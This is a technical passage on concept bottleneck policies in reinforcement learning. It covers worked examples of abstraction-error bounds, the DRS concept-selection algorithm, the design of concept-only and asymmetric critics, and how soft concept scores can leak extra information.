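These factors grow quickly as γ approaches 1, with the bound rising from 200ε at γ = 0.9 to 20,000ε at γ = 0.99. Abel and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and they note that the bound is uninformative once it reaches that value. It is therefore useful only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This requires merged states to agree to within 0.05 when γ = 0.9, where values can be as high as 10, and to within 0.005 when γ = 0.99, where values can be as high as 100.

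The bound is loose partly because it holds for any weights the planner uses to average the states in a group. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, derived bounds that show a benefit from weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them in the long run. A rarely visited state then has little influence on the average.

### A loop of four states

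A small example from Raman and colleagues shows how far the bound can be from the true loss. Four states, numbered 1 to 4, form a loop. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 for each action it takes in state 1 or 3, including staying, and 0 for each action in state 2 or 4. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent be equally likely to start in any state.

The best policy stays in an odd state and leaves an even one. An odd state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and an even state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 because the reward begins one step later. The mean of these two values is 9.5. The optimal action values are as follows.

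| State | Stay | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the agent can have only one binary concept. If the concept is "the number is even", it merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The merged states have identical rows in the table, so ε is 0. The bound therefore guarantees that the agent loses nothing, and the agent does reach 9.5.

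The concept "the number is divisible by 3" separates state 3 from states 1, 2 and 4. In state 3 the agent can stay and collect 10. It must take the same action in the other three states, and staying would trap it in 2 or 4 without reward, so its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches 3. If it moves right, state 2 is worth 9, state 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and state 4 is worth 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19. The mean over all four states is about 9.07, which Raman and colleagues round to 9.1. The largest loss is in state 1, where the agent gets 9.1 instead of the 10 it could collect by staying.

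The abstraction error for this concept comes from the "stay" column, where states 1 and 2 differ by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The bound on the loss is therefore 2 × 1.9 / 0.01 = 380, although the true loss is at most 0.9 and no state in the loop is worth more than 10.

A third concept, which is not in the original example, is "the number is at most 2". It merges state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4. The abstraction error is again 1.9 and the bound is again 380, but each group now contains one state where the agent should stay and one it should leave. The best deterministic policy stays in the first group and moves right in the second. An agent that starts in state 2 therefore remains there forever and earns nothing, although the state could be worth 9.

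| Concept | States merged | ε | Bound | Largest true loss | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Divisible by 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1.9 | 380 | 0.9 | 9.07 |
| At most 2 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 1.9 | 380 | 9 | 7.03 |

(Choosing at random helps with the third concept. If the agent stays in states 1 and 2 nine times out of ten and otherwise moves left, it eventually escapes from state 2, and the mean rises to about 7.55. An agent that can see the full state never gains anything from randomness in this way.)

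The bound correctly ranks the parity concept first, but it is the same for two concepts whose largest losses differ by a factor of ten. It can also be large when the true loss is zero. In the corridor from the first section, the concept "the goal is to the right" is enough to act perfectly. Yet if the corridor is ten cells long, the cells differ in value by up to 0.61, so the bound is about 122. Abstraction error is therefore useful for ranking concept lists, but it does not predict how large the loss from a list will be. Even the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct. Raman and colleagues need it for one of their theorems, on people correcting concept values, but they assume rather than prove that a lower abstraction error means a higher reward when the concepts are accurate.

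The effect of merging states also depends on the task. Abel and colleagues solved several small tasks with γ = 0.95, merging states whose action values lay within ε of each other and gradually raising ε. In Taxi, where the agent must take passengers to their destinations, the policy's value held steady until ε reached roughly 0.02, then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task's goal, since the agent can earn no reward once the merged states omit a fact it needs to finish the job. In a randomly generated task with 100 states, the value declined smoothly because many policies were nearly as good as the best one. DoorKey has the same structure as Taxi, so an agent that cannot tell whether it is carrying the key would probably fail completely rather than do slightly worse.

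### Choosing the concepts by algorithm

Anyone who builds a concept policy has to decide which concepts to include, usually by writing a list, training an agent, looking at the reward and revising the list. Raman and colleagues try to automate this by searching a large bank of candidate concepts for the best subset of a given size. Trying every subset is impractical, because their MiniGrid task has a bank of 44 binary concepts with more than seven billion possible subsets of 11, and testing each one would require training an agent. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the concepts are perfectly accurate and the optimal action values are known, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently.

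Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), avoids training an agent for each subset. It starts from an ordinary agent without a bottleneck and estimates action values for the states this agent visits. It then looks for concepts that keep states apart when their action values differ. Let Y(s, s′) be 1 if the algorithm counts two states as separated and 0 if not. DRS minimizes

Σ D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′))

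where the sum runs over all pairs of states. A pair that the concepts separate adds nothing, and a merged pair adds its Q-distance. The search has to respect four constraints:

- The subset contains at most k concepts.
- A pair counts as separated only if at least one selected concept has different values in the two states.
- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.
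- Among pairs in which the ordinary agent chooses different actions, the concepts separate at least a share ρ, which Raman and colleagues set to 0.75.

In the loop of four states with k = 1, the parity concept merges no pair that adds to the total, so its total is 0. "Divisible by 3" merges state 1 with both 2 and 4, while "at most 2" merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and each has a total of 3.8. DRS therefore correctly picks parity, but its objective, like the bound, does not distinguish between the other two concepts.

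DRS minimizes a total, so without the third constraint it could allow one very bad merge to avoid many mild ones. The constraint makes it deal with the worst pairs first. Raman and colleagues prove that with this constraint and ρ set to 0, DRS finds the subset with the smallest possible abstraction error. In their experiments, however, they drop the constraint because it was too strict and lowered the reward in CartPole, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version of DRS they tested.

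DRS also relies on estimated action values. Raman and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the true value, the chosen subset has an abstraction error at most 4δ above that of the best subset. Each Q-distance compares two estimates, so it can be off by 2δ. The chosen subset's error can be underestimated by that amount and the best subset's overestimated by the same amount, which gives 4δ. In MiniGrid, DRS still chose well when the ordinary agent had trained for only 100,000 steps.

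The search takes little compute because it treats states with identical values for every concept in the bank as one, and an agent visits far fewer combinations of concept values than the bank allows. In Pong, 228 binary concepts could form 2²²⁸ combinations, but 200,000 steps of play contained only 1,951. DRS took less than ten minutes in every environment, although it requires training an ordinary agent first.

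### When the predictor makes mistakes

A concept predictor can also merge states by mispredicting a concept. For example, two DoorKey images might differ only in whether the door is open. The concept "door open" should distinguish them, but if the predictor classifies the open door as closed, the action head receives the same concept values for both.

A variant called DRS-log takes this into account. It assumes that the predictor for concept j is correct with probability δⱼ and that its errors are independent. If the true values in two states differ, the predicted values differ when both predictions are right or both are wrong, which has probability

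δⱼ² + (1 − δⱼ)²

The probability that a concept still separates two states after prediction is about 0.91 at 95 percent accuracy and about 0.75 at 85 percent. A second concept that distinguishes the same pair raises this probability. With 85 percent accuracy each, at least one of the two keeps the pair apart with probability 1 − 0.255² ≈ 0.93. DRS-log replaces the yes-or-no test for separation with this probability, and takes logarithms to turn the product over concepts into a sum, which is easier to optimize. It may therefore select two overlapping concepts where the second would add nothing under plain DRS.

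Independence is a strong assumption, because images that look alike tend to produce the same mistakes. Raman and colleagues prove that no guarantee is possible without an assumption about where the errors fall. For example, the predictor for each concept that distinguishes the two states with the largest Q-distance could be wrong in one of those states and correct everywhere else. The two states would then have identical lists of predicted concepts, and the abstraction error would be as large as possible. In a task with a thousand equally common states, each of these predictors would still be 99.9 percent accurate.

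The lemma concerns the abstraction error, which can be large without a large loss of reward, as the loop of four states shows. But the lemma does show why average accuracy can mislead. A DoorKey predictor that misreads the door only when the agent is right in front of it would score very well on a random sample of images, yet the agent might never get through the door.

### What the selected concepts earned

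Raman and colleagues tested the algorithms in five environments: CartPole, a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and the insulin-dosing simulation, which they call Glucose. They trained each agent with six random seeds and kept a quarter of the concepts in each bank. They compared the algorithms with three other ways of selecting concepts: choosing at random, choosing those closest to being true half the time ("variance"), and choosing those that best accounted for differences in action values one concept at a time ("greedy"). They rescaled rewards in each environment to run from 0 to 100.

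When the agents received the true concept values, DRS beat the best of these alternatives in four of the five environments, by 159 percent in CartPole, 44 percent in Glucose, 28 percent in MiniGrid and 5 percent in Boxing. The percentages depend on where each environment's scale starts, and Raman and colleagues set the Glucose scale from the results themselves, so ranking the environments by percentage means little.

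The exception was Pong, where DRS did poorly with true concept values. With predicted values, DRS and DRS-log were among the best methods in Pong, MiniGrid and Boxing, and in CartPole both did at least 58 percent better than the alternatives. Glucose has no such comparison because its predictor made no errors. It is strange that the concepts DRS selected for Pong compare better with the alternatives when their values contain errors. Raman and colleagues suggest, without going into detail, that these concepts make better use of uncertainty.

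Part of the explanation may be that the action head received the predicted concepts as raw scores, not rounded to yes or no. A raw score for "the ball is above the middle" could be higher when the ball is far above the middle than when it is barely above it, which would give the action head a rough position that the true yes-or-no value does not contain. If so, the two conditions differ in more than accuracy, because the predicted concepts separate states that the true ones merge. Nobody has tested this by rounding the scores.

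DRS chose sensible concepts in MiniGrid. On average it selected three of the four concepts for the agent's direction, which is enough to identify all four directions, since the fourth applies when the other three are false. It selected one of the two opposite concepts for whether the door is open, three of the ten for the agent's position, and none for the horizontal position of the key or the door. The variance and greedy methods selected no direction concepts, and without them an agent cannot tell where a step forward will take it.

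Raman and colleagues also applied an adapted version of DRS to the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. The dataset has 312 attributes, from which earlier researchers had picked 112 by hand, and DRS with a budget of 112 chose the same ones. The variance method chose them too, which weakens the evidence for DRS. In this task, which has no sequence of decisions, preferring attributes that vary a lot was enough to recover the hand-picked set.

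### Too few concepts or inaccurate ones

An agent can confuse two states because no concept on its list distinguishes them or because the predictor gets a distinguishing concept wrong. The effect on the action head is the same in both cases. More training labels can improve the predictor, but a missing distinction requires adding a concept to the list.

Raman and colleagues varied the number of concepts and the accuracy of their predictors in CartPole, drawing from a bank of twelve binary concepts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reward never exceeded 38 with only two concepts, or 43 with predictors that were 85 percent accurate. With three concepts and 95 percent accuracy, the agent reached 77, or about 385 of a possible 500. Two binary concepts can distinguish at most four kinds of state, which is too few for a task with four continuous variables, however accurate the predictors are. A third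 concept also helps little if the predictor is wrong about each concept 15 percent of the time.

An accuracy of 85 percent is realistic for this task. Raman and colleagues trained image networks for CartPole that were at least 95 percent accurate on positions and angles and at least 85 percent accurate on velocities.

The learning curves in MiniGrid suggest that predictor accuracy and the number of concepts also matter at different points in training. Agents with more accurate predictors needed fewer steps to reach a given reward, while those with more concepts eventually reached a higher reward. This fits the theory, because an agent can learn to work around occasional errors by relying on other concepts, but training cannot recover a distinction that the concept list does not contain. The CartPole curves were noisier but showed the same tendency, and some agents with too few or too inaccurate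 concepts failed to learn at all.

The predictor accuracy needed for near-optimal reward depends on the task. With 95 percent accurate predictors, the MiniGrid agent reached a reward of 93, but the same accuracy was not enough for near-optimal reward in Pong and Glucose.

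## What the value estimate loses when the critic sees only concepts

Predicted concepts may give the actor enough information to choose the best actions without giving the critic enough to estimate future reward. A critic that receives only these concepts can mislead the actor, to a degree that depends partly on how the critic learns.

### A corridor with three cells

A shorter version of the corridor from the first section has three cells, which are one, two and three steps from the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is again 0.9, and every attempt starts in the farthest cell. The only concept is still "the goal is to the right", which is true in every cell and is all the actor needs. An agent that always moves right visits each cell once per attempt, and the true values of the cells, from nearest to farthest, are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

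A critic can learn from full returns by waiting until the attempt ends and using the discounted reward the agent collected as the target. A concept-only critic has to fit one number to three equally common targets, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Their mean, about 0.903, gives the smallest squared error.

Critics more often learn by *bootstrapping*, where the target is the next reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. Call the concept-only critic's single estimate v. The target is 1 in the cell next to the goal and 0.9v in the other two, so training settles where

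v = (1 + 0.9v + 0.9v) / 3

which gives v = 1/1.2, or about 0.833. This is lower than the mean of the true values because the critic treats the three cells as one place, from which a step to the right reaches the goal one time in three. In that imaginary task the agent needs three steps on average, and in the real corridor it needs two.

The one-step advantage estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The table compares these estimates with the true advantages of moving right and of staying put for one step.

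| Steps to goal | True value | Moving right, true | Moving right, estimated | Staying, true | Staying, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.167 | −0.100 | −0.083 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.090 | −0.083 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.081 | −0.083 |
| Average | 0.903 | 0 | 0 | −0.090 | −0.083 |

The actor can't distinguish the cells either, so what it learns depends on the averages in the last row. The average for moving right is still higher than for staying, by 0.083 instead of 0.090, so the agent keeps choosing the correct action.

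### Noise and bias

The estimates in the table contain two kinds of error. For moving right, they are wrong in every cell but correct on average, so this error is variance and averages out with more data. It can still skew the actor's updates in the short run. In the two cells farther from the goal, moving right and staying have the same estimated advantage, so a small batch with no visits to the cell nearest the goal would not train the actor to prefer moving right.

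For staying, the average advantage itself is wrong (−0.083 instead of −0.090), and more data will not correct it. This bias comes from bootstrapping. With full returns and the estimate of 0.903, the advantages of staying once and then moving right are −0.003, −0.093 and −0.174. Each is wrong, but their average is the correct −0.090. With full returns, the critic only supplies a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the result of every action alike, so the critic's errors cannot favour one action over another. With bootstrapping, the critic's estimate also replaces rewards that the agent has yet to collect, so its errors can bias the comparison between actions.

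The bias grows with the number of merged cells. In a corridor of ten cells, the bootstrapped estimate is 0.526 and the mean of the true values is 0.651, so the estimate is about a fifth too low.

PPO usually blends the two kinds of target using a parameter λ, which runs from 0 (one-step bootstrapping) to 1 (full returns). At λ = 0.95, a common setting, the critic in the three-cell corridor settles at 0.901. The average advantage of staying is then within 0.001 of the true value, so the bias is almost gone, but the estimates are still noisy.

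A critic that sees only concepts can lead the actor to learn a worse action. In the junction example from the discussion of state abstraction, the concept "in a room" merges a room worth 10 on the left with one worth 2 on the right, and only turning right earns an immediate reward, of 1. The critic gives both rooms the same value v, so the one-step bootstrapped estimate is 0.9v for turning left and 1 + 0.9v for turning right. Turning right looks better by 1 whatever v is, so the actor learns to turn right for a return of 2.8, although turning left would return 9. The actor would learn to turn left if it were trained with full returns, or with a blend of the two methods in which λ is above about 0.14.

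The usual setting of λ is therefore a good safeguard when the difference between merged states shows up within a few steps, but it is less effective the later the difference appears. At λ = 0.95, a reward fifty steps away keeps only about 8 percent of its proper weight in the blended target, and the rest has to come from the critic's estimates.

A concept list with zero abstraction error, by the measure Raman and colleagues use, would merge only states that have the same action values, so a critic that sees only the concepts could still represent those values exactly.

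### A task that becomes partially observed

An image of a whole DoorKey grid shows almost everything that matters, so the task is close to *fully observed*. In a *partially observed* task, which researchers model as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's input does not determine the state. A concept bottleneck makes a fully observed task partially observed for any network that receives only the concepts.

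Existing theory on *asymmetric* training is relevant here. In this method, which researchers often use for partially observed tasks, the actor receives limited information and the critic receives more, such as the simulator's state.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain why the extra information helps. Their actor bases its actions on an *agent state*, which is any summary of what the agent has observed so far. A symmetric critic receives only this summary, and an asymmetric critic receives the summary and the true state. They derive an upper bound on the error of each critic after a limited amount of training. For the asymmetric critic, the root mean squared error is at most

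ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift

The first term, ε_td, comes from making only K critic updates and shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4). The second, ε_app, grows with the error of the best estimate that the critic's form allows. The third, ε_shift, arises because the states the algorithm bootstraps from are distributed differently from the states it starts in.

The bound for the symmetric critic has corresponding versions of these terms plus one more:

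ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) · ‖ E[ Σₖ γ^(km) ‖b̂ₖₘ − bₖₘ‖ ] ‖

Here m is the number of real steps the algorithm takes before it bootstraps. The belief b is the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed, and b̂ is the probability given only the agent state. The inner bars denote the distance between b and b̂, from 0 to 1. The expectation starts from a given agent state, and the outer bars average over agent states, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

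A list of predicted concepts is an agent state without memory, so the formula applies to the corridor. The full image shows which cell the agent occupies, so b gives that cell a probability of 1. The concept leaves all three cells equally likely, so b̂ gives each a probability of 1/3. The distance between b and b̂ is 2/3, and with γ = 0.9 the first term of the sum alone is 20 × 2/3, or about 13.3.

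The actual error is far smaller than this term. Lambrechts and colleagues trace it to the gap between the true average value for an agent state, which is 0.903 in the corridor, and the value at which bootstrapping settles, which is 0.833. Like the bound on abstraction error, the formula identifies a source of error but gives little indication of its size. It correctly implies that more real steps help. If the critic bootstraps after two steps instead of one, it settles at 0.868, and after three steps at 0.903.

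A second bound covers the trained policy. It limits how far the best policy produced during training falls short of the best policy that uses the same agent state. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this shortfall is at most

ε_nac + 2ε_inf + C · (ε_actor + 2ε_grad + 2√6 · average ε_critic)

| Term | Source of the error | Effect of giving the critic the state |
|---|---|---|
| ε_nac | Limited number of policy updates | None |
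| ε_inf | Distance between b̂ and b under the best policy | Becomes zero |
| ε_actor | Limited data for each policy update | None |
| ε_grad | Advantages that the policy's own features cannot fit | Changes, and may grow |
| Average ε_critic | Errors of the critics used along the way | Loses ε_alias |

The factor C compares how often the best policy and the trained policies reach each situation. It is finite only if the trained policies keep some chance of reaching every situation the best policy reaches.

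The term ε_grad shows a drawback of the asymmetric critic, which supplies detail that a concept policy cannot use. In the corridor, an exact critic with access to the state would give staying an advantage of −0.1, −0.09 or −0.081, depending on the cell. The actor receives the same concept value in all three cells, so it can only fit the average, and the differences remain as error. The exact concept-only advantage is −0.090 in all three cells, which the actor can fit perfectly.

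Lambrechts and colleagues do not study concepts, so applying their results to concept bottlenecks is an inference. Their proofs assume a critic that is linear in fixed features, a policy of a similarly simple form, and natural policy gradients, which adjust each update for how strongly it changes the policy's action probabilities. Concept policies mostly use deep networks and PPO. The proofs also assume a fixed agent state, which fits an action head trained on a frozen concept predictor but not joint training, where the predictor keeps changing. A lower upper bound also does not guarantee a lower error in any particular task. The corridor and the junction are better evidence that the mechanism is real, because we can calculate the error exactly in both.

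### When access to the state misleads the critic

Giving the critic the simulator's state can also introduce errors. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) shows that a critic given only the state can be wrong about an agent that has a memory. One of the paper's tasks, Heaven-Hell, has a fork with a good exit on one side and a bad exit on the other. A priest elsewhere on the map can tell the agent which is which. An agent at the fork has better prospects if it has visited the priest, but the state is the same either way, so a state critic has to give both cases the same value. The actor therefore can't learn from this critic that the visit was worthwhile.

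Baisero and Amato prove that when an agent's actions depend on its history, the value of a state is generally not well defined, because the state does not record that history. Where the value is well defined, it can still be biased. Two histories can leave the agent with the same belief about the state but lead it to act differently, and a critic that sees only the state averages over them.

Their experiments on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs for each setting, show that this matters in practice. The state critic was competitive in only one task. It failed completely in four, settled slowly on inferior behaviour in two, and collapsed during training in the last. A critic that received both the history and the state was among the best in every task and was the only one to learn either version of Heaven-Hell.

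A state critic is unbiased for a concept policy without memory if the task is fully observed. The state then determines the image, the image determines the predicted concepts, and the concepts determine the action probabilities, so the state leaves out nothing about the agent's future behaviour. Baisero and Amato prove this for any policy that depends only on the current observation, provided that observations and states correspond one to one. The result therefore holds even though the actor discards most of the image.

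The exemption has limits. If the image omits something relevant, the value of a state is still well defined for a memoryless policy, but it may be biased. If the actor has a memory, as agents in partially observed team games often do, the critic must also receive the contents of that memory.

Most of the difficulty disappears if the critic receives the extra information in addition to the history. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that this information can be the full state or any signal that depends on it, such as a reading from an additional sensor or the action an expert would take. For a given history, averaging the values that use the signal over all possible signals gives the ordinary value of that history. So with exact values, the signal does not change the average policy update. It mainly affects the update's noise, which an informative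 signal can reduce.

Suppose the corridor critic also receives whether the agent is right next to the goal. With the concept alone, the full returns have a variance of 0.0060 around the critic's best estimate. The extra information reduces this variance by more than three quarters, to 0.0014, although the critic still cannot distinguish the other two cells.

The guarantee does not remove the bias in this example because the critic has no history. With one-step bootstrapping, its estimate settles at 0.818 for the two merged cells, whose true mean is 0.855. The estimated advantage of staying averages −0.088, which is closer to the true −0.090 than the concept-only critic's −0.083. A partial signal helps a critic that otherwise receives only concepts, but does not make it as accurate as one that also receives the images.

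Ebi and colleagues also propose two tests for choosing among signals. One, used before training, measures how strongly a signal is related to what the critic cannot yet explain. The other, used after training, measures how much the signal improved the predictions. In their experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state.

### Choosing the critic's input

These results leave the designer of a concept policy with four main options for the critic.

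| Critic's input | Can it distinguish states that the concepts merge? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts only | No | Biased when it bootstraps, and noisier |
| Image features shared with the actor | Only if the features preserve the difference | One network's training can affect the other |
| Raw image, through a separate network | Yes, if the difference is visible | Has to learn to interpret images by itself |
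| Simulator's state | Yes | Requires a simulator during training |

Ye and colleagues chose shared features for LICORICE, with the value estimate branching off before the concepts. In an appendix, they say that feeding raw images to both networks made the policy harder to train, and that a critic with only predicted concepts "may limit" the accuracy of the value estimates. They give no measured comparison for either claim. Their agents earned close to the full reward in all five tasks, so the shared design works, but this does not show how a concept-only critic would have done.

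The shared design also has a weakness that depends on how the layers are trained. If they are frozen together with the concept predictor, they have learned only from concept labels and may not preserve other facts the critic needs, such as the location of a goal that is not on the concept list. If they keep learning from the critic's errors, they can preserve those facts, but the errors also change the features used to predict the concepts. This is one way for information other than the named concepts to enter the concept values.

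A separate image network avoids that interference, but it has to learn what the pixels mean from the reward signal alone. A critic with the simulator's state can skip this step. Baisero and Amato point out that an early asymmetric method for robot learning benefited this way. Its camera had an unobstructed view of the whole workspace, so the state added no information to the image, but it was a short list of positions instead of pixels. Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Reinformed Dreamer* that asymmetric training has helped in fully observed tasks when more refined information about the state was available. Giving the critic the state takes almost no extra work when a concept policy is trained in a simulator, where a program often reads the concept labels from the internal state anyway.

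Published measurements of how much accuracy a concept-only critic loses are hard to find. *Prism* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it concerns performance. It compares agents with and without a concept bottleneck, trained with PPO and with DQN, a method that learns action values with a neural network, and finds no measurable loss. But agents can perform equally well with value estimates that differ greatly in accuracy, as the corridor shows, so this result does not establish how accurate the estimates were. A direct test would be to train the same concept policy with each kind of critic, then compare the critics' estimates with the returns the agents later collected. This would take little compute in a small grid world, where the true values can be calculated.

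### Agents that act on their value estimates

An unrestricted critic is possible only because the actor is a separate network. Value-based methods such as Q-learning and DQN have no actor, so they estimate the value Q(s, a) of every action and choose the action with the highest estimate. If those estimates depended directly on the image, so would the action, and there would be no bottleneck. Ye and colleagues therefore note that a value-based version of their agent would need Q(s, a) = f(g(s)), with the concepts between the image and the values.

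The network then has the same problem as the concept-only critic, and its errors directly affect which action the agent chooses. For instance, with one-step Q-learning at the junction, the agent would end up always turning right.

A network could in principle avoid part of this loss by computing the state's value from the image and only the actions' advantages from the concepts. An action value is the sum of the two, and the state's value is the same for all actions, so the choice of action would still depend only on the concepts. In the corridor, the concepts would then miss only the small differences between the advantages of −0.1, −0.09 and −0.081. The method doesn't help when states with the same concepts need different advantages, and it leaves part of every action value unexplained by the concepts.

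Another response is to make the concepts carry more information. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that each observe only their own surroundings. Its system, ELV, computes each agent's action values from concepts.

1. A recurrent network summarises what the agent has observed and done so far.
2. The network converts the summary into a fixed number of concepts. For each concept it computes one vector for "present", another for "absent", and a probability p. The concept's value is a mixture of the two vectors, weighted by p and 1 − p.
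3. A further network compresses the concepts of the whole team into a shared context. During training, this context has to be good enough to reconstruct the global state of the game.
4. The context determines how much weight each concept gets, both by itself and in combination with teammates' concepts. The action values are a linear function of the weighted sum.

Each agent's concepts must also be good enough to reconstruct its own observation. Both reconstruction tasks make the concepts carry information about the game that the value estimate might otherwise lack. ELV also gives the agents a bonus for reaching situations where it predicts the next concepts badly, which encourages exploration.

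Sun and colleagues tested ELV on a foraging game, where agents must cooperate to collect food, and on StarCraft combat scenarios, with five random seeds each. In the foraging game, ELV earned more reward than QMIX, a standard method for training teams. Both methods combined individual values into a team value in the same way, so they differed only in how they computed the individual values. In StarCraft, ELV's advantage was clearest in the hardest scenarios, and in one of them it won more than 90 percent of its battles.

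Value estimates computed from concepts can support strong play, but the results do not show that the bottleneck is harmless, because ELV differs from QMIX in several ways. In the scenario where the full system won more than 90 percent of the time, removing the exploration bonus sharply reduced its win rate. Sun and colleagues attribute ELV's gain over QMIX in the foraging game mainly to the concept-based value estimate, but the two systems also explore differently in that comparison.

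Their other ablations give better evidence about information loss. Performance fell sharply on the complex maps with 8 concepts instead of 16 or 24, while using 24 brought little benefit on small maps. We would expect this if a short list of concepts merges states with different values, though a smaller network might also do worse for other reasons. Removing the reconstruction of each agent's observation hurt performance most in a battle of six units against eight and made little difference in another scenario. Sun and colleagues suggest that reconstruction stabilises concepts across diverse unit types, which is puzzling because each side in that battle has only one type of unit. No ablation in the main text removes only the reconstruction of the global state, so its contribution is unclear.

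ELV also gives up much of the purpose of a bottleneck. Its concepts aren't named in advance, so Sun and colleagues work out afterwards what each one responds to. In one battle, they found that "Concept 9" was associated with a particular enemy. Each concept is also a vector, which can hold far more information than whether something is present. The team value used in training can depend on more than the concepts, because QMIX's combining network has access to the global state.

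A similar compromise appears in agents that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) puts a concept bottleneck inside such a model, so the part after the bottleneck has to predict future states and rewards. The premise is that a predefined list of concepts cannot realistically cover everything relevant in a reinforcement learning task, so the bottleneck also includes "unknown" concepts without labels. Training penalizes overlap between these and the named concepts. The unknown concepts can then represent whatever the named ones leave out, but a person cannot read them.

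### The cost of a critic that people cannot read

An unrestricted critic leaves an actor-critic agent's decisions as readable as before, because the trained agent acts without the critic. However, the reasons training produced that policy become harder to understand. Suppose a DoorKey agent has learned to hesitate in front of open doors. The critic may have undervalued the second room at some point in training, but if it estimated values from image features, nobody can trace the error to a concept.

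The loss is greater if people want to use the value estimates after training, perhaps to display the agent's expected performance or to raise an alarm when it suddenly drops. The critic then has to keep running alongside the agent, and its estimates can't be explained in terms of concepts. An operator could see the estimate fall from 0.9 to 0.3 while every concept on the list stayed the same.

One remedy is to give the critic more named concepts than the actor receives. In the corridor, adding "steps to the goal" would make the critic exact and keep it readable. The tests that Ebi and colleagues propose could help choose such concepts. But the extra concepts need labels, and the critic would still miss anything the list leaves out.

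Designers can also train the agent with an unrestricted critic, then fit a separate, concept-only value estimate to the trained agent's full returns. In the corridor, this estimate would be 0.903 in every cell, which is correct on average and free of bootstrapping bias. It would give people a readable forecast, but they could not use it to explain what the actor learned from the original critic.

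## When concept values stop meaning what their names say

Training a concept policy doesn't guarantee that a value such as "door open: 0.97" describes the door and nothing else, as a person reading it would assume. The number can carry information beyond the concept's stated meaning, which is called leakage, or it can be wrong. A high reward doesn't rule out either problem, because leakage can raise the reward when the concept list is too short, and an action head can earn almost full reward from values that are mostly wrong.

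### A distance hidden in a door score

In a hypothetical variant of DoorKey, the goal lies somewhere along a corridor behind the door, in a new place at each attempt. The agent earns a reward only if it chooses "done" while standing on the goal. The concept list includes "door open" as a soft score between 0 and 1, but nothing about the goal. If the score describes only the door, the agent can't detect when it has reached the goal.

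Suppose that joint training nevertheless produces the following scores for images with an open door.

| Steps to the goal | "Door open" score | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

The third decimal is the distance to the goal. Every score still counts as "open", so the concept error is zero, and the concept loss hardly differs between the rows. The action head can recover the distance by subtracting 0.97 and multiplying by 1,000. If the ten distances from 0 to 9 are equally likely, the third decimal carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, while whether the door is open carries at most one bit. An observer would see the agent stop at exactly the right place even though every concept on the list stayed the same.

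Reward can produce such a code because, in joint training, its gradient reaches *g* through the door score. Suppose the action head initially chooses "done" slightly more often when the score is lower. On the goal, "done" has a positive advantage, so PPO makes it more likely, partly by changing *g* to lower the score. Elsewhere in the corridor, "done" has a negative advantage, and PPO raises the score. Once the scores differ a little, making the action head more sensitive to them earns more reward, and that sensitivity in turn strengthens the gradient reaching *g*.

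The concept loss does little to prevent this. With cross-entropy, if the door is open and the predicted probability is p, the gradient with respect to the raw score is p − 1. At p = 0.97 that is −0.03, and the factor λ can shrink it further. A complete concept list would remove most of the incentive. If the list included an accurate "steps to the goal", encoding the distance in the door score as well would bring no extra reward.

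Hard concepts eliminate this code, because 0.970 and 0.979 both become "open" before the action head receives them. If reward still trains *g* through an approximate gradient, *g* could learn to output "closed" on the goal as a signal to stop, but this would show up as a concept error. Freezing *g* after training it on labels prevents reward from creating any code. But soft scores can still carry information beyond their concepts, as experiments with image classifiers showed in 2021.

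### The evidence from image classifiers

If a model does better with a concept's predicted value than with its true value, the prediction must contain extra information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied this test to the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts in each bottleneck. Models that received the concept's true value had a root mean square error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which used the predicted value, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts.

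Margeloiu and colleagues found that sequential models, in which *g* trains on the labels alone, performed about as well as the true concept. The models' errors were lower by 0.02 to 0.09 for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth. These small gaps fit what Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

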